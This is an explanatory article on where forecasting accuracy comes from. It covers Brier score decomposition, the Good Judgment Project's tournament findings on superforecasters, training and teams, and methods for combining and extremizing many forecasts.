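# Is forecasting accuracy a property of institutions or of individuals, and can it be built?

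## What it means for an organization to forecast accurately

Many organizations make forecasts as part of their work. Weather services publish the chance of rain, central banks project inflation, intelligence agencies estimate whether a government will fall, and firms predict next year's sales. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket mainly collect forecasts, letting anyone answer or bet on questions about public events and keeping a record. Some of these organizations predict better than others, and researchers disagree about why.

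How an organization can improve its forecasts depends on where accuracy comes from. If the skill lies in particular people, the organization has to find and hire them, and it loses the skill when they leave. If the skill lies in procedure, the organization can write the procedure down and others can copy it. If accuracy depends mostly on the subject, an organization that forecasts wars or financial crises may never be as accurate as a weather service, whoever works there.

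Forecasters can be compared only on forecasts that events can settle. "The regime could fall" is consistent with any outcome, but "a 30% chance that the president leaves office before 1 July" can be checked, because the question resolves by that date (events settle the answer, under rules fixed beforehand). One such forecast still proves little about the forecaster, since things with a 30% chance do happen. Judging a forecaster takes many resolved questions and a rule for scoring them.

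### The Brier score

The usual rule for scoring probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, certainty in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores are twice as large as modern ones.

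Brier worried that forecasters would publish whatever earned the best score instead of what they believed. Squaring the error prevents this. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) explains what goes wrong under a rule that uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. Lower scores are better under both rules. Under the plain-distance rule, an honest forecast of 70% scores 0.42 on average and a false 100% scores 0.30, so forecasters do better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast averages 0.21 and the exaggerated one still averages 0.30.

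A single number does not tell anyone why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, divided the score into three parts, which Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Computing the parts starts with grouping all forecasts that have the same stated probability. For each group, p is the stated probability, q is the share of the group's events that happened, and w is the group's share of all forecasts. The base rate, b, is the share of events that happened across the whole set.

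- Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen, and it depends on the questions alone.
- Discrimination is the sum of w(q − b)² over the groups. It grows as the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not.
- Calibration error is the sum of w(p − q)². It is zero when 70% of the events given 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. Within a group of forecasts that all give probability p, the fraction q whose events happen score (p − 1)² each and the rest score p². The average, q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is the group's calibration error. The average of q(1 − q) across the groups equals b(1 − b) minus discrimination, which is the spread of the groups' q values around the base rate b.

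Two hypothetical units in an agency answer the same 100 questions, half of which resolve yes. Unit A assigns a 90% probability to fifty of them, and 45 of those events happen. It assigns 10% to the other fifty, and 5 happen. Unit B sorts the questions into the same two groups but assigns them 70% and 30%. The table also includes a forecaster who says 50% every time.

| | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
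|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Unit B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both units score 0.16 for discrimination because the events in their two groups happened 90% and 10% of the time. Each frequency is 0.4 away from the base rate, and 0.4² is 0.16. Unit B's stated probabilities miss those frequencies by 0.2, which gives it a penalty of 0.04. It sorts events as well as Unit A does but is underconfident, with forecasts closer to 50% than its knowledge warrants.

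*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) shows how to understand the parts of the Brier score without the formulas, by comparing three scores. Unit B's forecasts score 0.13 as issued and 0.09 when each probability is replaced by the observed frequency of the event for that probability. Forecasting the base rate every time scores 0.25. The calibration error is the difference between the first two scores, 0.04, and the discrimination is the difference between the last two, 0.16.

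An organization needs very different remedies for poor calibration and poor discrimination. An editor who knew Unit B's habits could change every 70% to 90% and every 30% to 10%, and as long as those habits held, Unit B would match Unit A without learning anything new about the world. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that, in general, a statistical correction can repair calibration after the fact but cannot improve discrimination. A unit that cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones needs better information or better judgment.

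Calibration alone is a poor guide to forecast quality, as the forecaster who always says 50% illustrates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which forecasters predict which of 100 cardinals will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance, which is perfectly calibrated but says nothing about who will win. A second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is less well calibrated, since one in five of the 10% group won, but it is more informative. The full Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099, though the gap looks small.

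### Why raw scores do not compare

A hypothetical Unit C forecasts coups, and 5% of its questions resolve yes. Its staff know only that figure, so they forecast 5% every time. Their Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, about half of Unit A's 0.09. Unit C scores well because coups are rare, even though it has no discrimination.

Averaging scores over different kinds of questions can also distort comparisons between forecasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 even-chance questions and 50 questions on rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly and guesses on the rest gets an average score of about 0.125, where lower is better. Another forecaster has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15. That forecaster averages about 0.10 and looks better overall. If the rare events are disasters,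 an agency might well prefer the first forecaster.

Differences between questions can account for far more of the variation in forecasting scores than differences between forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven AI language models on a common set of questions and attributed 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. The paper warns against treating this as a general law, because seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely. People may also differ from one another more than these models did. Still, a difference between two agencies' average scores probably reflects, in large part, the subjects they forecast.

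Even the split into parts can mislead when the questions are a mixture, because, as Merkle and Hartman observe, the base rate of such a set depends on which answer counts as "yes". Suppose 10 of 100 governments fall in a year, and a forecaster who knows only this gives every government a 10% chance of falling. If all the questions read "Will it fall?", the result is 0.09 − 0 + 0, which shows no discrimination. Now suppose fifty of them read "Will it survive?" instead. The same forecaster gives those a 90% chance of yes, and 45 of them resolve yes, as do 5 of the other fifty. The discrimination score is now 0.16 and the total is still 0.09, exactly matching Unit A's record. Unit A may therefore have deep insight, or may know one base rate and face questions with mixed wording. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the parts over the possible ways of labelling the answers.

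Forecasters can also choose what they answer and when. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo and colleagues (2017) note that a person's average score depends on which events that person decides to forecast. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Timing matters because an election is easier to call the night before than six months ahead. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded tournaments in which competitors gave probabilities on the same questions and earned scores as these resolved. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) describes topics ranging from naval clashes in the South China Sea to the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The organizers computed a score for every day a question was open, averaged these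 within each question, and then averaged across questions, so that a question open for months did not outweigh one open for a week.

### Baselines

A score therefore means little until one compares it with what an unskilled or rival forecaster would have scored on the same questions. Meteorologists reserve the word "skill" for the margin over such a baseline. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that forecasts may become more accurate simply because the weather has become easier to forecast. One common measure of skill is the share of the baseline's error that a forecaster removes, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. Against the base rate, Unit A removes 64% of the error, Unit B 48% and Unit C none.

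The base rate is the natural baseline where records exist. In Brier's example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21. But nobody knew that rate in advance, and a forecaster relying on an old average of 20% would have scored 0.22. For things that change slowly, such as an interest rate, "no change" is often the harder baseline to beat. The working group also warns in its guide against pooling dissimilar cases, since a forecaster can seem skilled merely by knowing that one region is wetter than another.

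Where neither baseline fits, as with most one-off political questions, researchers compare forecasters with one another. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scores each forecast and subtracts the score of the crowd's forecast, which is the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people on the same question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) rescales the scores on each of 398 questions to the same average and spread before combining them, so that easy and hard questions count equally.

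Both methods need people who answered the same questions. Without that overlap, the comparison rests on a statistical model. ForecastBench, a running contest between AI systems and people, includes superforecasters, whom earlier tournaments had identified as exceptionally accurate. It adjusts every score for the estimated difficulty of the question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters took part in July 2024 and that some AI systems share no questions with them. Only the AI systems that came in between connect the two. Good Judgment raises the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). It has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but its opponents agree with it on this point.

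A forecast can also be accurate, even by a proper measure, without being useful. The working group's guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

### Telling the person from the institution

Even a fair score applies to a published forecast, which seldom has a single author. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, a study of Canadian intelligence reports, Mandel and Barnes (2014) call such a forecast "an organizational product" because managers and colleagues contribute to it. Three tests could help separate these contributions.

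Accuracy is persistent if those who were accurate in one period are accurate again in the next. If last year's best forecasters were merely lucky, they should fall back to the average this year. Luck can be hard to spot because the answers to different questions are often correlated. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who treats a coming election as already decided and answers every question about the following year's policy accordingly. If the race is even, that forecaster has a 50% chance of scoring very well. Scoring over several separate periods reveals this kind of luck, though a small edge takes a great many questions to detect. Persistence alone doesn't show whether accuracy comes from individuals or from the institution. An agency may do well for ten years because it kept the same good analysts or because it kept the same good habits. If its record holds while the staff changes,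 the habits look more important.

A person's performance is portable if it survives a move to another organization. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) tested this in *Can They Take It With Them?* by following star security analysts, who assess companies' shares for investment firms, as they switched employers. They distinguished moves to stronger firms from moves to weaker ones, and analysts who moved alone from those who brought colleagues. A skill that belongs entirely to the person should survive every kind of move. But job moves are not random. Firms tend to hire analysts away after an unusually good year, and a worse year would probably have followed anyway, so the fair comparison is with equally rated stars who stayed.

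The cleanest test of whether structure affects accuracy assigns a large pool of forecasters at random to work alone, join a team or receive training. Because the groups are otherwise similar, any difference between them beyond chance comes from the arrangement. Such experiments can also show that an arrangement helps some people more than others. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, access to a statistical model's predictions helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. These experiments are weaker as evidence about institutions, because volunteers who answer questions online for a few months have no boss or budget to think about. An intelligence agency is unlikely to assign its analysts at random.

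These tests show little about how the subject being forecast affects accuracy, because each compares people or arrangements within one field. Measuring that effect requires applying similar methods in different fields and comparing how far they beat the baseline in each.

The literature contains four competing views of where forecasting accuracy comes from. The first is that some people consistently forecast better than others and take the skill with them when they leave an organization. The second is that accuracy comes mainly from combining many forecasts, whose errors partly cancel, so the choice of any one forecaster matters little. The third is that working arrangements such as review, feedback and teamwork would improve almost anyone's forecasts. The fourth is that some subjects are much more predictable than others, and neither talent nor procedure can do much to close the gap.

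## The case that accuracy belongs to individual forecasters

Most of the evidence that forecasting skill belongs to particular people comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournaments, which IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran from the University of Pennsylvania. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) write in *Superforecasting* that the project aimed to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction and whether anything could help the rest improve. They report that ACE involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

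### The tournament and its volunteers

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments from the tournament's first two years, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examines the individual forecasters over the same period. IARPA chose the 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked.

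The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American men, and the average age was 36. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The reward for accuracy was a high place on a leaderboard.

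The tournament used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, on which always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Because volunteers chose which questions to answer, the researchers rescaled scores within each question before comparing people.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes the project's own report that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA then stopped funding the other university groups.

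In *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project*, Campbell (2015) describes volunteering for the project's fourth season after hearing a radio story about the project.

The project trained some of its volunteers, put some in teams and combined their forecasts with its own formulas, so its win did not show where the accuracy came from. The case for talent depends on how individual forecasters performed.

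### Whether the best stayed the best

Luck affected scores in ACE. One question in the first year asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates over the following months. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

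Luck averages out over many questions. Mellers and colleagues (2015) followed 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people, was 0.88, while pure luck would give a value near 0. The researchers also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when each person had tried about 15 on average. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others.

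After the first year, the project took the top five people from each of its 12 experimental conditions, roughly the top 2%, and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five elite teams. Trained forecasters competed for places only against others with the same training. In the second year, the group outperformed everyone else by a wide margin instead of falling back toward the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports the same pattern two years in a row. Kokotajlo says roughly 70% kept their standing from one year to the next, compared with about 2% if rankings were random.

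These figures somewhat overstate the role of talent. The superforecasters spent their second year working with other superforecasters, and the project had no control group of top performers who stayed where they were. The better surroundings may have offset the drop in accuracy expected as their luck faded.

Forecasters who were never promoted give a cleaner measure of whether skill lasts. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared the rankings of ordinary forecasters in consecutive seasons. They found a correlation of 0.38 in prediction polls and 0.20 in prediction markets, where one large bet can determine a forecaster's result for the season. Both figures are probably lower because the best forecasters were left out. Across all forecasters, Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* finds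 0.70 among 990 active forecasters, but its accuracy scores also give credit for answering more questions, so part of that correlation reflects diligence. Skill does last, but a correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the next season's ranking unexplained.

### What good forecasters are like

Tests taken before the tournament predicted accuracy only weakly. In the 2015 study, accuracy correlated at 0.23 with a test of abstract pattern reasoning, at 0.22 with political knowledge and at 0.10 with a questionnaire on willingness to consider opposing evidence. The volunteers were a clever group, scoring about as well as MIT students on a short test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers, and a narrow range of ability tends to shrink such correlations.

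In his earlier research on political experts, Tetlock emphasized the distinction between "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. In ACE, whether people rated themselves as hedgehogs or foxes did not significantly predict their accuracy.

Forecasters' behavior during the tournament mattered more. The number of forecasts a person made per question correlated with accuracy at 0.49, and time spent before forecasting at 0.30. Part of the first correlation is unsurprising because people who revise their forecasts can use later news, and the advantage of frequent updating disappeared when the researchers scored only first forecasts. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. It is hard to say whether this willingness to work is a talent or a response to being in an elite team.

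Practice seems to have reduced the advantage of forecasters who scored higher on the pattern-reasoning test. The correlation between test scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

### What an hour of training and a team could do

The same project produced the best evidence that accuracy doesn't depend on talent alone. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or with others. The training module took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from the base rate of similar events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the first year the project also tried a module on imagining scenarios, which helped less.

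Some volunteers worked entirely alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25 people who shared news and criticized one another's reasoning. In the first year, the teams were the most accurate, followed by the people who could see the spread, and then by those who worked entirely alone.

The table gives average second-year Brier scores from Mellers and colleagues (2014), on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

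| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8%, joining a team lowered them by 18%, and doing both lowered them by 28%. Superforecasters scored 51% lower than untrained people working alone. The project may have underestimated the effect of training, because some people in the second-year "untrained" group had taken the scenario module a year earlier.

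These results support both sides. The gap between superforecasters and trained teams, 0.19 against 0.28, is larger than any effect of training, which favors selection. But the gains from training and teams were measured with random assignment, while the superforecasters' lead combines the effects of ability, effort and elite teammates. In the 2015 study, traits measured beforehand had a combined correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, and training and team membership together had one of 0.34. Intelligence and political knowledge still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for training and teams, so neither influence accounts for the other.

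### What kind of error the gains removed

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzes the project's data to examine how each method worked. It illustrates its three terms with a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and this variation reflects information because it is correlated with the outcome. One who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. One who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

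The model applies the same idea to world events. It assumes an event happens when a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of everything relevant, is above zero. Forecasters base their predictions on Z, an imperfect impression of Z*.

- Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*.
- Information is the covariance of Z and Z*, meaning how far they move together. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect foresight.
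- Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance, which is the movement in the forecaster's impression that has no connection with events.

Satopää and colleagues estimated these quantities from forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, then calculated how much each quantity contributed to each improvement in the Brier score. The table gives the reductions as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

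| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams against individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams against individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

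Noise reduction contributes the most in every row. Even the training, which the project designed to correct biases, worked almost entirely by making forecasts less noisy. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their accuracy more to discipline than to an unusual ability to interpret the news.

This finding weakens the view that accuracy depends on rare talent, because an organization can reduce noise without finding exceptional people. But superforecasters had to be consistent to qualify, so their low noise estimate is partly a result of how the project chose them. The noise term may also include whatever the model fails to capture, a possibility that Satopää and colleagues tested for but could not rule out. Superforecasters also knew more, with an information estimate of 0.60 against 0.32 for untrained individuals.

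### Elite crowds against ordinary ones

An organization usually wants one forecast from a group, and good forecasters might add little once a large crowd's errors cancel. Atanasov and colleagues tested this on 136 questions in the tournament's fourth season. They compared elite and ordinary forecasters in a prediction poll, where teams discussed their forecasts, and in a prediction market, where a program was always available to trade. The elite groups had 139 and 122 members, and the ordinary groups had more than 400 each.

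| Brier score of the combined forecast (0 to 2) | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team prediction poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Elite crowds scored about 21% lower on average than ordinary crowds, and lower scores are better. Polls scored slightly lower than markets, but the difference could be due to chance. Who made the forecasts mattered more than whether they used a poll or a market. It also mattered more than how the forecasts were combined. A plain average of the elite poll scored 0.166, while a tuned and weighted formula applied to the ordinary poll scored 0.203. Any two of the ten elite teams that the researchers sampled, about 24 to 28 people in total, would have beaten the whole ordinary poll.

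Lower noise probably doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' lead. Averaging hundreds of forecasts should cancel most of their random error, so if superforecasters were only less noisy, much of their lead should have vanished in the combined forecast. Instead, the lead persisted, and it was entirely in discrimination. The two crowds had similar calibration errors in the poll, and the elite crowd's error was somewhat larger in the market. The superforecasters' better discrimination may have come from ability or from following the questions more closely.

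Skill also carried over from markets to polls. In the third season, people who had earned elite status by making money in a market did as well in the elite polls as newcomers who had earned it in polls. This shows only modest portability, since everyone stayed within the same project and answered the same sort of question, unlike star analysts who change firms.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Elite forecasters were not randomly assigned to a system, and most of those with a choice stayed with polls, which may have helped the polls a little. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season, so the study compares people with a proven record to people who mostly had none. Managers face that choice, but the comparison does not measure talent alone.

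### Reading skill from written explanations

Finding elite forecasters this way takes a season or more of scored questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, published in June 2026, tests a faster method. GPT-4o, a language model, read more than 55,000 explanations that ACE forecasters had written for their forecasts. It rated each for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or showing extreme confidence, and a statistical procedure combined the ratings into one score.

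The score had a correlation of 0.51 with a person's accuracy over a season, compared with 0.39 for older methods of text analysis. Its correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast was only 0.19. Accurate forecasters tended to write explanations that relied on facts, matched the probability they gave and paid attention to timing. Weak forecasters oversimplified, or argued from the details of the case without considering how often such things happen.

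Past accuracy predicted later accuracy better than the explanation score did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.55 from one season to the next. The explanation score was also much better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones, as average accuracy rose steeply across the bottom third of scores and much more slowly after that. The method also worked on a separate set of forecasts, where the correlation for individuals was 0.46.

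This only partly supports the view that forecasting accuracy is a talent. Skilled forecasters reason differently from others, so their accuracy is more than luck. But the 45-minute training module taught several of their reasoning habits, such as starting from the base rate.

### The claim about analysts with secret information

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. Versions of it circulated during the tournament. Campbell quotes an April 2014 National Public Radio story, according to which "one report" had found that the project's predictions were often better than those of analysts with classified access.

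The figure comes from Tetlock, who said in a remark that Kokotajlo quotes that the project had outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community "by 25 or 30 percent". The traders in that market were professional analysts with classified information. Atanasov and colleagues make a similar claim without the figure, citing a 2016 working paper by Goldstein and co-authors on the accuracy of the same market.

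The comparison was between two combined forecasts, the project's and a market price. It does not show that a typical superforecaster beat a typical analyst by 30%, much less that secret information is useless to the people who have it.

Tetlock added that superforecasters were beating the project's own public market by about the same margin. If so, the analysts' market was about as accurate as a market of volunteers without access to secrets. The fourth-season scores fit this reading. The elite poll scored 27% better than the ordinary public market, and a market of elite forecasters scored 20% better. Most of the superforecasters' margin over the analysts could therefore come from choosing forecasters by their record, and the rest from how their forecasts were combined. On questions like these, which people could research from public sources, access to secrets seems to have helped less than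 the claim's admirers or the agencies might have expected.

### The objection from economic forecasting

Evidence from professional economic forecasters gives the talent view less support. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions of inflation, growth and similar figures, to test whether forecasters' records differed by more than luck would produce. They found little sign that the best forecasters were really better than the rest, though a small group did very poorly.

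One reply is that the two groups differ. ACE drew thousands of volunteers, some of whom looked at a question once while others revised their answers for months. Economists who forecast for a living have similar training, use the same official statistics, and can see much of what their rivals publish. They may all be about equally skilled, in which case their records would differ mainly by luck even though skill is real.

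The other reply is that economists had fewer independent chances to outperform one another than ACE forecasters did, so a modest edge could go undetected. ACE questions ranged from bond yields to the Syrian civil war, and Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 between people's forecasts on different events. An economist who forecasts growth and inflation every quarter for ten years also makes many forecasts, but a single recession can make almost everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction for several quarters.

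Neither reply removes the practical difficulty that an organization hiring only trained professionals may gain little from ranking them. But differences appeared even among superforecasters. In the third season, those returning from the elite teams had error scores about 13% lower than those newly promoted from working alone, though an extra year working with elite forecasters may explain some of the gap.

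The evidence is most consistent about the weakest forecasters. In the economists' survey, a group did markedly worse than the rest, and the written explanations of ACE forecasters were most informative about the least accurate of them. An organization can probably identify the staff whose forecasts it should ignore well before it can identify its best forecaster.

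## The case that accuracy comes from combining many forecasts

If accuracy comes from combining many forecasts, an organization that can identify its worst forecasters but not its best one can exclude the worst and average the rest. It would lose little by doing this, because individual errors partly cancel. One group of reasonably informed people would then forecast about as well as another, much as one random sample of voters is as useful to a pollster as another.

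### Why a crowd beats its average member

This view rests on an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the forecasts

The crowd's forecast, m, is the plain average of the individual forecasts, and the spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and m. If one forecaster's forecast is p and the outcome is o (1 or 0), the forecaster's error is p − o, which equals (p − m) + (m − o). Its square is (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − o) + (m − o)². Averaging over all the forecasters removes the middle term, because the distances above and below m cancel. The crowd's squared error therefore equals the average individual squared error minus the spread.

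Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.0867. Their mean forecast is 0.733, and the variance of the forecasts around it is 0.0156. The squared error of the mean forecast is 0.0867 − 0.0156 = 0.0711, which matches (0.733 − 1)².

The spread can never be negative, so on any question the crowd does at least as well as its average member. A manager who would otherwise pick a forecaster at random should average the forecasts instead. But disagreement doesn't by itself make the crowd more accurate. If the third forecaster had said 0.1, the spread would have grown to 0.069, but the average individual error would have grown by more, to 0.353, raising the crowd's error to 0.284.

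The identity does not guarantee that the crowd beats its best member. In the example, the forecaster who said 0.9 scored 0.01, far better than the crowd. Treating forecasters as interchangeable also requires assuming that nobody can identify the best one beforehand. That assumption seems roughly true of the professional economists whose records D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan studied, but it was false in the ACE tournaments, where elite crowds' scores were about a fifth lower (better) than those of ordinary crowds.

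### Medians, weights and extremizing

Forecasts can also be combined by taking the median, which is 0.7 in the example. A single extreme estimate has little effect on it. Another method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. It gives 0.76 here, because the 0.9 forecast lies further from the other two on the log-odds scale.

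An organization can also give more weight to people with better records. If the third forecaster gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the combined forecast is 0.775. Weighting by past accuracy makes the result depend partly on individual skill. It needs long records to work, because weights based on a dozen questions would mostly reward luck.

Extremizing pushes the combined probability nearer to 0 or 1. The usual formula replaces p with

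p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is greater than 1. At a = 2, the mean of 0.733 becomes 0.883. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so odds of 2.75 to 1 become about 7.6 to 1. Since the event happened, the squared error falls from 0.071 to 0.014. Had it not happened, the error would have risen from 0.54 to 0.78.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving a combined forecast further from 50% tends to improve it. The first reason is that the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so someone who ought to say 97% can err upward by at most three points but downward by far more. Random error therefore pulls the average toward 50%, but not the median. The second reason, which also applies to the median, is that each forecaster is cautious because each knows only part of what the group knows.

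A coin example from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, shows why an average of forecasts can be too close to 1/2. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Two experts each see one separate flip, and both flips land heads. Each expert correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3, so their average is also 2/3. Someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. Extremizing the average, by raising its odds to the power a, gives 3/4 when a is about 1.6.

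*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared these rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, first with every forecast counted equally and then with recent forecasts counted more heavily.

| Rule | Equal weights | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
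| Mean of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Mean of log-odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Giving every question the base rate of 36% would have scored 0.230, so even the crudest rule cut that error by 40%. Favoring recent forecasts helped more than extremizing did. Sevilla chose the values of a (1.50 and 1.55) that best fit these same questions, so extremizing looks somewhat better here than it would on new questions. A value of about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden derived from theory without using the Metaculus data, did equally well in the weighted version.

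### When extremizing backfires

Suppose the two experts had watched the same flip. Their two reports of 2/3 would then rest on one flip's worth of evidence, and pushing the average to 3/4 would be a mistake. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that shared information reduces the right amount of extremizing, and can even make the best combined forecast less extreme than the average. The paper notes that real experts often have similar training and use similar models. Analysts in one agency who read the same reports probably share more information than volunteers scattered across the internet.

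The usual formula also pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is the wrong reference point for rare events. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days. An average forecast of 30% there means forecasters have seen signs of rain, but with a = 2 the formula lowers it to 16%, back toward the base rate. If two forecasters had each moved from 10% to 30% on separate evidence, Bayes' rule would put the combined chance at about 62%. Sevilla's data support measuring from the base rate. Pushing away from 36% instead of 50% lowered the weighted score from 0.111 to 0.106, although the 36% was calculated from the outcomes of the questions being scored.

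Some forecasts are already too extreme. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured the calibration of the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket over 353 million trades. For each kind of question, Le estimated a slope that works like *a* in the extremizing formula, provided the prices have no overall lean toward yes or no. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a month before they closed, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather contracts in their last hour had a slope of 0.69. Across all horizons, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. A single value of *a* that corrected the political prices would make the weather prices worse.

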